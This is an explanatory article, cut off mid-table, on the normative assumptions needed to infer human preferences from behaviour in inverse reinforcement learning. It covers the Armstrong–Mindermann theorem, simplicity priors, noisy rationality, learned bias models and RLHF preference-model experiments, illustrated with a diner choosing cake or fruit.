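# Normative assumptions for inferring human preferences from behaviour

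## Why the same behaviour fits many different preferences

Normative assumptions are premises about what people want, or how well they reason, that an observer needs to infer a person's preferences from behaviour but cannot get from the behaviour itself. The term comes from work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward function, a numerical description of what it wants, from its behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that even a complete record of what someone does in every situation fits any reward function if nobody knows how rational the person is. Possible sources of the extra premises include the regret people feel, the values they profess, their emotions, the inner structure of their decision-making and other people's judgements about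 them.

A canteen offers cake and fruit every evening, and one diner always takes the cake. The diner may prefer cake, or may want to eat fruit but give in on seeing the cake. A helpful friend would pass the cake in the first case and hide it in the second, but could not work out which case applies by watching the diner take cake on more evenings.

### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same model of the world as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each moment the agent is in a state (for the diner, standing at the counter with both dishes in view) and picks an action (take the cake, take the fruit). A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent's policy, π, specifies how it acts in every state. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each action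 in each state, such as 1 for cake and 0 for fruit. Reinforcement learning starts from R and looks for a policy that earns the most reward over time, whereas IRL starts from the policy, or samples of it, and infers R. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had two uses in mind, teaching machines a skill from demonstrations and finding out what reward function a natural system is optimising.

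One reason to infer R from behaviour is that people often cannot write the reward function down. Rawat and Rust (2026) make this point in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its older counterpart in economics. They contrast chess, where 1 for a win and −1 for a loss will do, with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what to write. A machine could simply copy what people do, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it may have to outperform the people it learned from, work in surroundings they never faced, or be open to inspection. A copy of the diner's policy hands over cake, which doesn't help when the canteen serves pie and yoghurt. A reward function that scored sweetness and freshness would still apply. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's reason for learning the reward function, that it is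 "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

The method works at scale where its assumptions roughly hold. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers who know their way home come close to choosing the best route by their own standards, but the diner's choice may be further from the best.

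### Ambiguities that are harmless or curable

Ng and Russell identified a central difficulty they called degeneracy, in which the same policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) classified its causes.

Some of the ambiguity is a matter of units. An optimal agent behaves the same if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, or if the same constant is added to the reward in every state, because the ranking of policies doesn't change. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or cents. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) represent the same preferences. However, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling travel decisions, notes that adding a constant is harmless only when the length of the episode is fixed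 or otherwise controlled. If a diner can leave the table early, a bonus for every further minute gives them a reason to stay.

Amin and Singh also point out that a reward function that gives every state the same value makes all behaviour optimal, so no experiment can rule it out. They define the problem so that a method has to find the right answer only when the agent's true reward is not constant. This is sensible, but it is already a small assumption that does not come from the agent's behaviour.

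A more serious ambiguity arises when the observer has watched the agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh draw a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, and pass through it whenever a shortest path allows. If the walls are moved, the two hypotheses predict different routes. In one rearranged maze, the agent gives up on x when x is 11 or more steps away and y is 4 or fewer, which shows roughly how much it values x relative to y.

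An observer who can redesign the environment freely can recover an agent's preferences to any desired precision. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the agent's best and worst states by having it choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time. It then offers each remaining state for certain against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is about to switch. If the diner likes cake best and an empty plate least, and gives up a certain bowl of fruit for the gamble once the chance of cake passes 60 per cent, fruit sits at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round halves the remaining uncertainty for all states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision wanted. Estimates from a single environment are far less accurate. In simulations on ten-by-ten grids with rewards of up to 10, the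 best of the single-maze estimates still had an error above 5.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour in one fixed environment reveals the reward function only up to a "potential", a bonus added on entering a state and subtracted on leaving it. These bonuses cancel along any path, so they don't change the policy. If the transition rule changes, they no longer cancel, and reward functions that differ by a potential predict different behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition rules determines the reward up to a constant.

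All of these remedies assume that the agent's choices are optimal, or optimal apart from random variation of a known form. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) loosens this assumption. It uses several imperfect demonstrators, declares a ceiling on how much reward each one forgoes, and keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays below their ceiling. Adding demonstrators can shrink this set of reward functions but never enlarge it. However, the guarantees hold only if the declared ceilings are true, and the ceilings must be supplied along with the demonstrations. If we declare that the diner forgoes almost nothing, the method concludes that fruit is at best slightly better than cake, but if the ceiling allows the diner to forgo everything, the method rules out no reward functions.

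### Planners and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann considered the case where nobody can declare such a ceiling. They modelled a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R represents what the person wants. The planner represents all of the person's rationality and bias, and it maps any reward function to the policy that someone who reasons that way would follow if they had those wants. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π when p(R) = π.

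R-cake is a reward function that gives cake 1 and fruit −1, and R-fruit is its opposite. At least four pairs of a planner and a reward function lead to eating a slice of cake every night.

| Reading of the diner | Reward function | Planner | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants cake | R-cake | Takes the action with the highest reward | Serve cake |
| Anti-rational, wants fruit | R-fruit | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Serve fruit |
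| Indifferent to both | 0 for everything | Takes cake whatever the reward | Nothing; neither dish matters |
| Impulsive, wants fruit | R-fruit | Takes the best action, except that sweet food in reach wins | Serve fruit and hide the cake |

The anti-rational diner and the impulsive diner want the same dinner, but they differ in how they make choices. Impulse distorts the impulsive diner's choices only when sweet things are involved. The anti-rational diner always chooses the opposite of what they want, so if they take the stairs, they must prefer the lift.

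Observing the diner in other situations does not separate the four readings. Suppose the diner asks the canteen each morning to leave cake off the menu, which looks like strong evidence of a struggle with impulse. The rational reading still fits, because a reward function assigns numbers to actions in states, so the diner can enjoy making the request in the morning and enjoy cake in the evening. The anti-rational reading reverses both signs, and the indifferent reading adds another habit to the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann give a construction that always works. The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the highest-scoring action, so the pair reproduces the policy exactly. Rawat and Rust warn economists about a similar reward, the logarithm of the probability with which the person chooses each action, which fits any data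 perfectly but need not be the true reward.

The general result is Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem: for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. The second part of the theorem is that any planner able to produce π does so for some reward function, which is true by definition. So behaviour rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that could never have produced it. Suppose the diner's only wish is to see the canteen close. Combined with a planner that takes cake whatever the diner wants, that wish fits the nightly slice as well as a love of cake does.

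Nobody would believe this about the diner. But the disbelief draws on a view of how minds work, and that view is what the observations leave out. In terms of probability, the chance of seeing π given R is a sum over planners,

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

and it has no value until someone says how likely each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann see here a case of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without further premises. Pairs that fit in a trivial way, like the planner that ignores its reward, are degenerate pairs. The natural move is to throw them out for being contrived and keep the simplest pair, but degenerate pairs turn out to be among the simplest, for reasons that belong to the next section.

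### What a wrong guess can cost

An agent that cannot learn R might still hope to act in a way that does tolerably well whatever R is. How badly it does has a standard measure, which machine learning calls regret, though no feeling is involved. Formal regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward a policy earns:

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R),

where V(π, R) is the total reward that π can expect to collect if R is the true reward function, and V\*(R) is the most that any policy could expect.

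Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a bound on formal regret for a neighbouring problem, a robot whose reward signal may be false in unknown ways. Armstrong and Mindermann carried it over by treating a person's imperfect behaviour as the corrupted signal. Whatever policy the agent follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could suffer under any reward function:

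max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose a household robot serves a diner for 30 evenings, and the dish the diner wants is worth 1 and the other 0. If the robot serves cake on k evenings, its total reward is k if the diner prefers cake and 30 − k if the diner prefers fruit. These totals always add up to 30, so the robot can't raise one without lowering the other. The regrets are 30 − k and k, and the larger is always at least 15, half the maximum possible regret. The robot can keep it to 15 only by splitting the evenings equally. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same arithmetic in a world of two states, where no policy can do better than alternating between them, and alternating still loses half the attainable value.

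Hedging of that kind is the best case. A robot that settles on "rational and wants cake" because the pair fits every observation will serve cake on all 30 evenings, and its regret is the full 30 if the diner wanted fruit. The bound concerns only the worst case, and someone who is nearly sure that the diner likes cake can expect to lose little by serving it. But the theorem implies that watching the diner alone could not have made them nearly sure.

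### Why better prediction does not help

In most sciences, a tie between theories that make the same predictions has little practical importance. Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No measurement can distinguish the two, so a physicist who starts out thinking the angels a million times less likely should still think so after any experiment. But an engineer who believed in the angels would build the same satellites as one who believed in general relativity.

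Rival accounts of a person's preferences can be tied in the same way, and their relative probability is just as fixed. The difference is in how people use the theory. Someone who only wants to forecast tomorrow's dinner can pick any of the four pairs. A machine that tries to give the diner what they want must use R without the planner that made the forecast correct, and the four pairs then lead to different dinners. A reader who commented on Armstrong's essay gave two less comfortable cases. Perhaps a coffee drinker would rather drink less coffee but cannot wake up without it, so helping means giving them less coffee. By the same reasoning, someone who has never tried heroin would be happy on trying it, so perhaps abstaining is a mistake and helping means giving them heroin. Nearly everyone accepts the coffee argument as at least possible and rejects the heroin argument, but the behaviour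 alone does not justify that distinction.

More data would not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would add nothing. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch again. One can say that the agent wants the first button pressed and the switch coerces it, that it wants the second button pressed and the switch frees it, or that the switch changes its preferences. Even complete knowledge of the agent's behaviour does not determine which of these interpretations to choose.

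### Normative assumptions

Choosing between preferences that fit the same behaviour requires a further assumption. In *Normative assumptions*, the post that set out the idea, Armstrong defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between two pairs, (p, R) and (p′, R′), that lead to the same policy. Because the policy is the same, no observation can establish the assumption. Armstrong also holds that such an assumption is part of what defines a person's reward function, which a later section discusses.

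A normative assumption can take the form of an extra update rule. An observer might start with even odds between two explanations of a diner's behaviour: the diner is rational and wants cake, or is impulsive and wants fruit. Both explanations predict that the diner will choose cake every night and grab the plate within a second of seeing it, so ordinary updating on this evidence leaves the odds at 1 to 1. The observer could then add the premise that a choice made in under a second counts four to one in favour of impulse over considered preference. After one quick grab, applying this premise changes the odds of rational to impulsive to 1 to 4.

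The same premise can also be built into the prior, the probabilities the observer holds before seeing any behaviour. Any pair in which people immediately snatch what they truly want starts with a quarter of the weight of a pair in which they snatch on impulse. The odds therefore start at 1 to 4, and the observations don't change them, so the observer reaches the same conclusion. The two forms are equivalent in principle, but Armstrong notes that in practice either one may be feasible to compute when the other is not.

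People disagree about how much such premises must contain. Under Armstrong's post on buttons, one commenter objected that a few obvious tests rule out the alarming cases. For example, someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, presumably did not want to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that each such test removes some reward functions, but replied that so many remain that supplying enough tests amounts to writing out the right reward function by hand. The commenter has a point in that the theorem does not show that IRL must fail, and Armstrong says in the same exchange that he wants to make it work. But the sandwich test is itself a normative assumption, because it relies on the person having chosen competently, and under the anti-rational reading they did not.

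People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, with far less evidence than a complete policy, and their judgements often agree and often predict what happens next. Armstrong's example is the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, shifts the price someone will pay for a bottle of wine. Formally, one could just as easily say that these buyers value paying prices that resemble their social security numbers, but almost nobody does. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond favouring simple explanations. When the diner reaches for the cake again, his friends may well agree on whether to pass the plate or move it away, but find it hard to say what rule they used.

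## Two default assumptions: simplicity and near-rationality

Scientists usually keep the simplest of several theories that fit the same data, and observers usually suppose that a person whose wants are unclear knows roughly what they are doing. Both habits are attractive as normative assumptions because neither requires studying the particular diner. But preferring simple explanations does not rule out even the most absurd accounts of the diner. Assuming near-rationality rules out some of them, but it leads observers to misread anyone whose mistakes follow a pattern.

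### Simplicity as program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of it. A million ones in a row have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program for them is much shorter than the list itself. A simplicity prior gives a program of n bits a probability proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the probability.

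A simplicity prior settles many questions that observation leaves open. For example, the sun could logically rise every day until next Tuesday and then stop, but a program for that must specify a date, which makes it longer than a program for the sun rising every day. However, Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a simplicity prior would not pick out the right planner and reward function.

Suppose the shortest program for the diner's complete policy takes a million bits. Then no compatible pair of planner and reward function can be much shorter. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the policy, and the instruction to do so takes only a few bits, so a much shorter pair would give a program for the policy of less than a million bits, which is impossible.

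Three degenerate pairs come close to this minimum because each is little more than the policy's own program. One pairs the indifferent planner, p_π, with a reward of 0 for everything, which takes a million bits plus the few needed to write "ignore the input" and "0".

The greedy planner, p_g, takes the action with the highest immediate reward:

p_g(R)(s) = argmaxₐ R(s, a).

In most programming languages, p_g is a short loop that keeps the best action found so far. It is paired with R_π, the reward for doing what one does, which runs the policy's program and returns 1 if an action matches the result and 0 otherwise. The double negative, (−p_g, −R_π), negates both the planner and the reward. The diner then gets a reward of −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always chooses the action with the lowest reward.

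If the wrapping takes 200 bits, each of these pairs takes about 1,000,200 bits. But the diner never makes a mistake under the greedy pair, while every action is a mistake under the double negative.

Sensible accounts of a person also have double negatives, which reverse both the planner and the reward function. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R), the original policy. Engineers often describe a controller as minimising a cost rather than maximising a reward, and the two descriptions need programs of about the same length. But someone who mistook the cost for a reward would pursue what the controller avoids.

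### What the proofs cover

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the most sensible account of the diner and every other pair takes millions of characters. Translating between two given languages adds at most a fixed length, but that length can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "c-reasonable" languages, in which turning any compatible pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, or into its own negative, adds at most c bits. They proved that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair, and any pair is within c bits of its negative.

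They leave the question of how small c must be to intuition, but the choice matters. Under a simplicity prior, a pair that is 10 bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight, and a pair that is 200 bits longer gets less than 10⁻⁶⁰ of its weight. Two hundred bits is a small difference in length compared with a million bits, so a degenerate pair can be among the shortest and still be very improbable if a sensible pair is 200 bits shorter.

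Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible pair is well above the minimum length, and offer arguments they describe as mostly qualitative. A sensible pair has to specify, for every situation, how far the person falls short of their own interests, which makes it longer. Many of those values also depend on who is judging. In the studies they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. If two observers who know the whole policy can still divide it differently, then each division contains information that the policy lacks. Finally, despite a long history of attempts, no one has found a simple method for inferring what people want from their behaviour.

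One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission to NeurIPS 2018 raised both weaknesses, asking for an upper bound on the constant c and objecting that the submitted version assumed the complexity of the sensible pair without justifying it. Their reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the score. The published paper calls the claim a conjecture but still gives no figure for c.

One good reason to doubt the conjecture is that programmers shorten code by dividing it into reusable parts, and a division into beliefs and goals looks like one of the most useful. When hockey teams change ends after the first period, a description of each team as wanting to score in the other's net needs only a small correction, whereas a list of their movements has to be rewritten from scratch. Armstrong replies that the division that compresses a program best is unlikely to be the one that separates preferences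 from everything else. In his view, people find the division into beliefs and goals easy because they have a built-in ability to think about minds, and a machine without that ability might not find it easy. He grants that it might after all, and thinks the question is worth testing.

Even if the hockey argument is right, simplicity is not enough to infer a team's preferences. If the shortest program for the team's play contains a part that represents its goals, then a sensible pair is close to the minimum complexity. But the degenerate pairs can wrap that same program, so they remain within c bits of it, as does the pair describing a team that wants to lose but plans badly enough to win. Simplicity would no longer count against the sensible pair, but it would favour it by a few bits at most, and those bits would depend on the choice of programming language rather than on what the players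 want.

A natural fix is to penalise running time as well as length. The greedy pair looks wasteful because, with ten dishes on the counter, it runs the diner's policy ten times to find the one action that scores 1. Armstrong and Mindermann considered two such measures, one that adds the running time to the length and one that adds its logarithm. Neither measure rules out the indifferent pair, which runs the policy only once. Nor does either rule out the other two pairs if a planner may read the reward function's code, because the planner can then recognise the wrapping, take out the policy and run it directly.

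Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because the greedy planner and the zero reward are each about as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. However, an observer could still treat the diner as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest, and could divide the complexity in any proportion by changing that split.

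### Noisy rationality

The usual alternative is to assume that people tend to choose what is better by their own standards. Under noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action a is

P(a) ∝ exp(b·Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take a and choose well afterwards. The number b measures how reliably they pick the better option. At b = 0 they choose at random, and as b grows they almost always take the best action. Mathematicians call this formula the softmax.

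The diner who always takes cake fits the formula only if the gap in value is infinite, so consider a neighbour who takes cake on 80 per cent of evenings and fruit on the other 20. Cake is four times as likely as fruit, which gives

exp(b·(Q(cake) − Q(fruit))) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4,

so b times the gap equals ln 4, or about 1.39. If b = 1, cake is worth 1.39 more than fruit. If b = 2, the neighbour is more reliable and the gap is 0.69, but the preference is the same. If b = −1, the neighbour tends to take the worse option, and fruit is worth 1.39 more than cake.

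The observations determine only the product of b and the gap. The size of b is mostly a question of units, but its sign decides whether the neighbour likes cake. Observers who use the formula assume the sign is positive before they see any data. This assumption rules out the anti-rational planner but not the greedy pair, because a diner who wants exactly what they do is perfectly rational.

Economists call the same formula the logit model, but many of them interpret the randomness differently. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists who model choices over time assume that people act on information the observer lacks. On this reading, the neighbour chose correctly every evening, and took fruit when, for example, there had been cake at lunch. If the randomness represents error instead, some of those fruit evenings were mistakes. Both readings give the same estimate of 1.39, and nothing in the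 neighbour's record of dinners supports one over the other. But a helper who believed some of the choices were mistakes might replace the fruit with cake.

### Modelling the mistakes

Random error is a poor description of many human mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. Noisy rationality cannot represent a consistent underestimate of how long work takes. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. An observer who attributes the lost sleep to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine that drew this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could do it again.

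*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt to build such mistakes into the planner. Its simulated people choose by the softmax formula, but may hold false beliefs and discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. If k = 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

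In one of their examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Her behaviour can be explained by naive planning: she prefers the café from a distance and does not foresee that the doughnuts will tempt her when she gets near. If she had simply preferred doughnuts, she would have gone to another branch of the same shop that was closer to her starting point. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, meaning that she predicts her own future choices correctly, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

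Evans and colleagues' program assigns probabilities to combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise and foresight, and updates those probabilities after each walk. It infers from Alice's walk that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not enough to resist the doughnuts.

The researchers then compared the program with human judges. In one test, both were given a case in which a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the roundabout route. A model that ignores temptation infers a preference for doughnuts. The program gave a probability of 59 per cent that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges agreed. The human result has a margin of plus or minus 7 points, so it is consistent with an even split. In a separate test, 120 people who had already seen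 signs that the walker liked the café rated explanations based on temptation highest. Without that background, people more often mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing about the nearer shop, or a plain preference for one branch. The program also ranked these explanations highly.

These tests measure agreement with human judges, who must already rely on assumptions about how people err. Evans and colleagues listed an alternative standard as a priority for later work. Their program can also find only the kinds of human error that someone programmed it to look for.

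Shah and colleagues tried to avoid that limit by learning the planner from data. They generated 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, and simulated twelve kinds of agent. Some planned optimally and others were short-sighted, impatient, overconfident or underconfident, and each kind came with and without random noise. A neural network then had to infer from 8,000 demonstrations both how an agent planned and its preferences.

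Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers relied on assumptions. They supposed that a walker plans the same way in similar mazes, and added one of two further premises. In one version, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations. In the other, they gave it no rewards, but started it as an optimal planner and adjusted it from there. The table gives the results for the walker that actually planned optimally. The first column of figures shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward function.

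| How the program modelled the walker | Reward earned | Moves predicted when the walls changed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning method, assumed optimal | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network that started optimal, then adjusted | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network that learned everything from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

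The network that learned from scratch was the best at predicting the walker's moves but the worst at recovering its rewards. The exact method recovered the rewards almost perfectly but predicted barely a quarter of the moves, partly because many squares offer several equally good moves. This is the clearest experimental illustration of the gap between predicting behaviour and identifying what an agent wants.

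Across all twelve walkers, learning from known rewards earned an average of 89.5 per cent of the maximum, and adjusting from an optimal start earned 86.4. A network that assumed noisy rationality earned 79.7 per cent, and one that assumed optimal planning earned 67.0. Learning the biases therefore helped, but Shah and colleagues thought the gain was smaller than the loss from planning with an imprecise network. But an exact method can still do badly if its assumption is wrong. When the optimal walker's choices became noisy, the exact method's score fell from 98.1 to 8.7 per cent.

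A known bias can even make inference easier. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational agent stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which one it values more. An optimistic agent risks it and heads for the one it values more. But the observer must know that the agent is optimistic rather than, for instance, fond of danger.

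### How wrong a model of behaviour can be

No one has a complete model of human error, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much error the standard models tolerate. They first used a strict test, which a model passes only if every reward function it infers ranks all policies in the same order as the person's true one. Noisy rationality tolerates only one mistake under this test, a wrong but positive value of b. The assumption of optimal choice tolerates none, except in a trivial case with one state and two actions.

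An observer can fail the test by misjudging how much someone discounts the future. Suppose a person finds an apple today and a slice of cake tomorrow equally attractive. If tomorrow's pleasures count for 90 per cent of today's, the cake is worth 1.11 apples. If they count for half, it is worth 2. The person should then choose an apple and a half over the cake in the first case, and the cake in the second, if both are offered today. Skalse and Abate proved that a wide class of models, including all the standard ones, fails when the observer is wrong about the discount rate or about how actions lead to outcomes.

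They also tried a looser test, which requires only that a small error in the observed policy lead to a small error in the reward function. The standard models fail this as well. Someone who takes cake on 50.1 per cent of evenings and someone who takes it on 49.9 per cent behave almost identically, yet under noisy rationality they have opposite preferences. These results concern the worst case and do not show how often a real observer would meet it. They do show that making a model more realistic is not guaranteed to bring the inferred reward function closer to the true one.

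Knowing a person's bias exactly may still not be enough to infer their preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses the example of a person who may buy a gym membership, exercise, and later enjoy the benefits, or go home at any point before that. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Before they join, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive person therefore buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it, and a resolute person buys it and sticks to the plan.

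Now compare a second person, who enjoys signing up but finds membership a burden whether or not they exercise.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising, as a member | −16 | −56 |
| Going home, as a member | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Whole plan, discounted hyperbolically | 1 | 1 |
| Whole plan, without discounting | 13 | −7 |

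The two compare their options in the same way at each point, so they behave identically, whether both are naive, sophisticated or resolute. Even an observer who knows exactly how they discount can't tell them apart. But a friend who wanted to help them act on their long-term interests, giving later rewards their full weight, should urge the first to join and exercise and the second to stay away.

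Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. In nearly every environment with a fixed end, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but makes different choices optimal under exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. The exception is when both forms of discounting treat the first step of delay identically. An observer may therefore be able to predict an impatient person's choices from their behaviour without knowing how to advise them to choose more patiently.

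Recent work has also relaxed the assumption that people are near-rational from the start. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning how to get what they want, like a new diner who has not yet tried the dishes. They still assume that the learner ends up near-rational, in the sense that either the learner's average formal regret shrinks towards zero or their behaviour approaches noisy rationality over time. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible for others.

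### Changing the person's answers to fit the model

One can try to make people choose as a model assumes, instead of improving the model of how they choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this approach for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In RLHF, people compare two examples of behaviour, and a program infers a reward function from their answers. This inference requires a preference model, which is an assumption about what people are comparing.

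In the experiments, participants watched pairs of short clips of a vehicle on a grid. Each move cost 1 point, a coin earned 1 and the destination earned 50. Suppose that in one clip the vehicle makes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, and in the other it makes three moves towards the destination. If people compare the points collected within each clip, called the partial return, they should prefer the first clip, which scores −2 against −3. If they compare formal regret, meaning how far each clip departs from the best possible driving, they should prefer the second.

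The researchers taught all participants the scoring rules, and so knew the reward function that the program was supposed to recover. They then tried to steer participants towards one model or the other. In one experiment they showed 39 people each clip's partial return and 43 people its regret, while 42 people saw neither. Both displays moved answers significantly towards the intended model (p < 0.01). No one could produce such a display outside a laboratory, because it requires the reward function that the program is meant to recover.

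Training is more practical, and lessons in calculating partial return or regret also shifted answers significantly towards the model being taught (p < 0.01 for both, with ten people per group). When participants moved to a different game, the training in partial return still had an effect, but the training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, and note that untrained participants already answered much as the regret model predicts, so training had less room to change their answers.

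The easiest method was to change the question. A control group of nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups of nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The question about immediate outcomes moved answers towards partial return (p < 0.05), but the question about decision-making produced no significant shift. In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved answers in the intended direction, and one significantly moved them towards a model it was not meant to promote.

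Closer conformity usually helped the program learn a reward function that led to good driving. But people trained in partial return followed that model closely, and the program still learned worse reward functions from them than from the untrained group. The training and question experiments also had small samples, and their significance tests compared individual answers rather than people, so a few unusual participants could have a large influence on the results.

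Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. In their experiments, they could check what the program learned against the scoring rules they had taught. Nobody has scoring rules for the diner, so if a new question changed his answer from cake to fruit, researchers could not check this way whether the question had corrected a misleading answer or caused him to give one.

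## Regret as a sign of what people wanted

A diner's answer to a question before dinner may not reflect what he wants, but he may also judge the dinner afterwards without being asked. If he takes the cake and half an hour later wishes he had taken the fruit, most people would conclude that he wanted fruit and chose the cake by mistake. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong bases a normative assumption on this habit, which is that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about a person's reward function.

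Felt regret is the emotion of wishing one had chosen or fared differently. To feel it, people must compare what happened with what they wanted or expected, using their own standards, so the observer doesn't have to supply any. Regret about an outcome ("I wish it hadn't rained on the picnic") shows which outcome the person preferred. Regret about a decision ("I saw the forecast and should have booked a hall") also shows that they reasoned badly by their own standards. Regret about a decision is therefore evidence about both the reward function and the planner.

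The observer still has to assume that the complaint is about the cake, because a rational diner could simply enjoy complaining.

### A sword or a phone

Armstrong works through a small example. Someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". This person says "happy" after getting the sword and "unhappy" after getting the phone. Four constants, any of which can be negative, make up the reward function:

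- α is the extra reward for receiving the sword rather than the phone.
- β is the extra reward for saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- γ is a further reward for saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" after receiving the sword.
- δ is the same further reward after receiving the phone.

The words have no built-in meaning here, so a person can want to say anything.

After the sword, saying "happy" earns β + γ more than saying "unhappy", so a rational person who says "happy" has β + γ ≥ 0. After the phone, saying "happy" would earn β + δ more, but the person says "unhappy", so β + δ ≤ 0. For the anti-rational planner, both conditions reverse: β + γ ≤ 0 and β + δ ≥ 0. α appears in neither condition because chance decides which gift arrives, so what the person says doesn't constrain which gift they want.

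With β = 0, four readings fit the same behaviour.

| Planner | α | γ | δ | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5 | 1 | −1 | Wants the sword, tries to be honest and succeeds |
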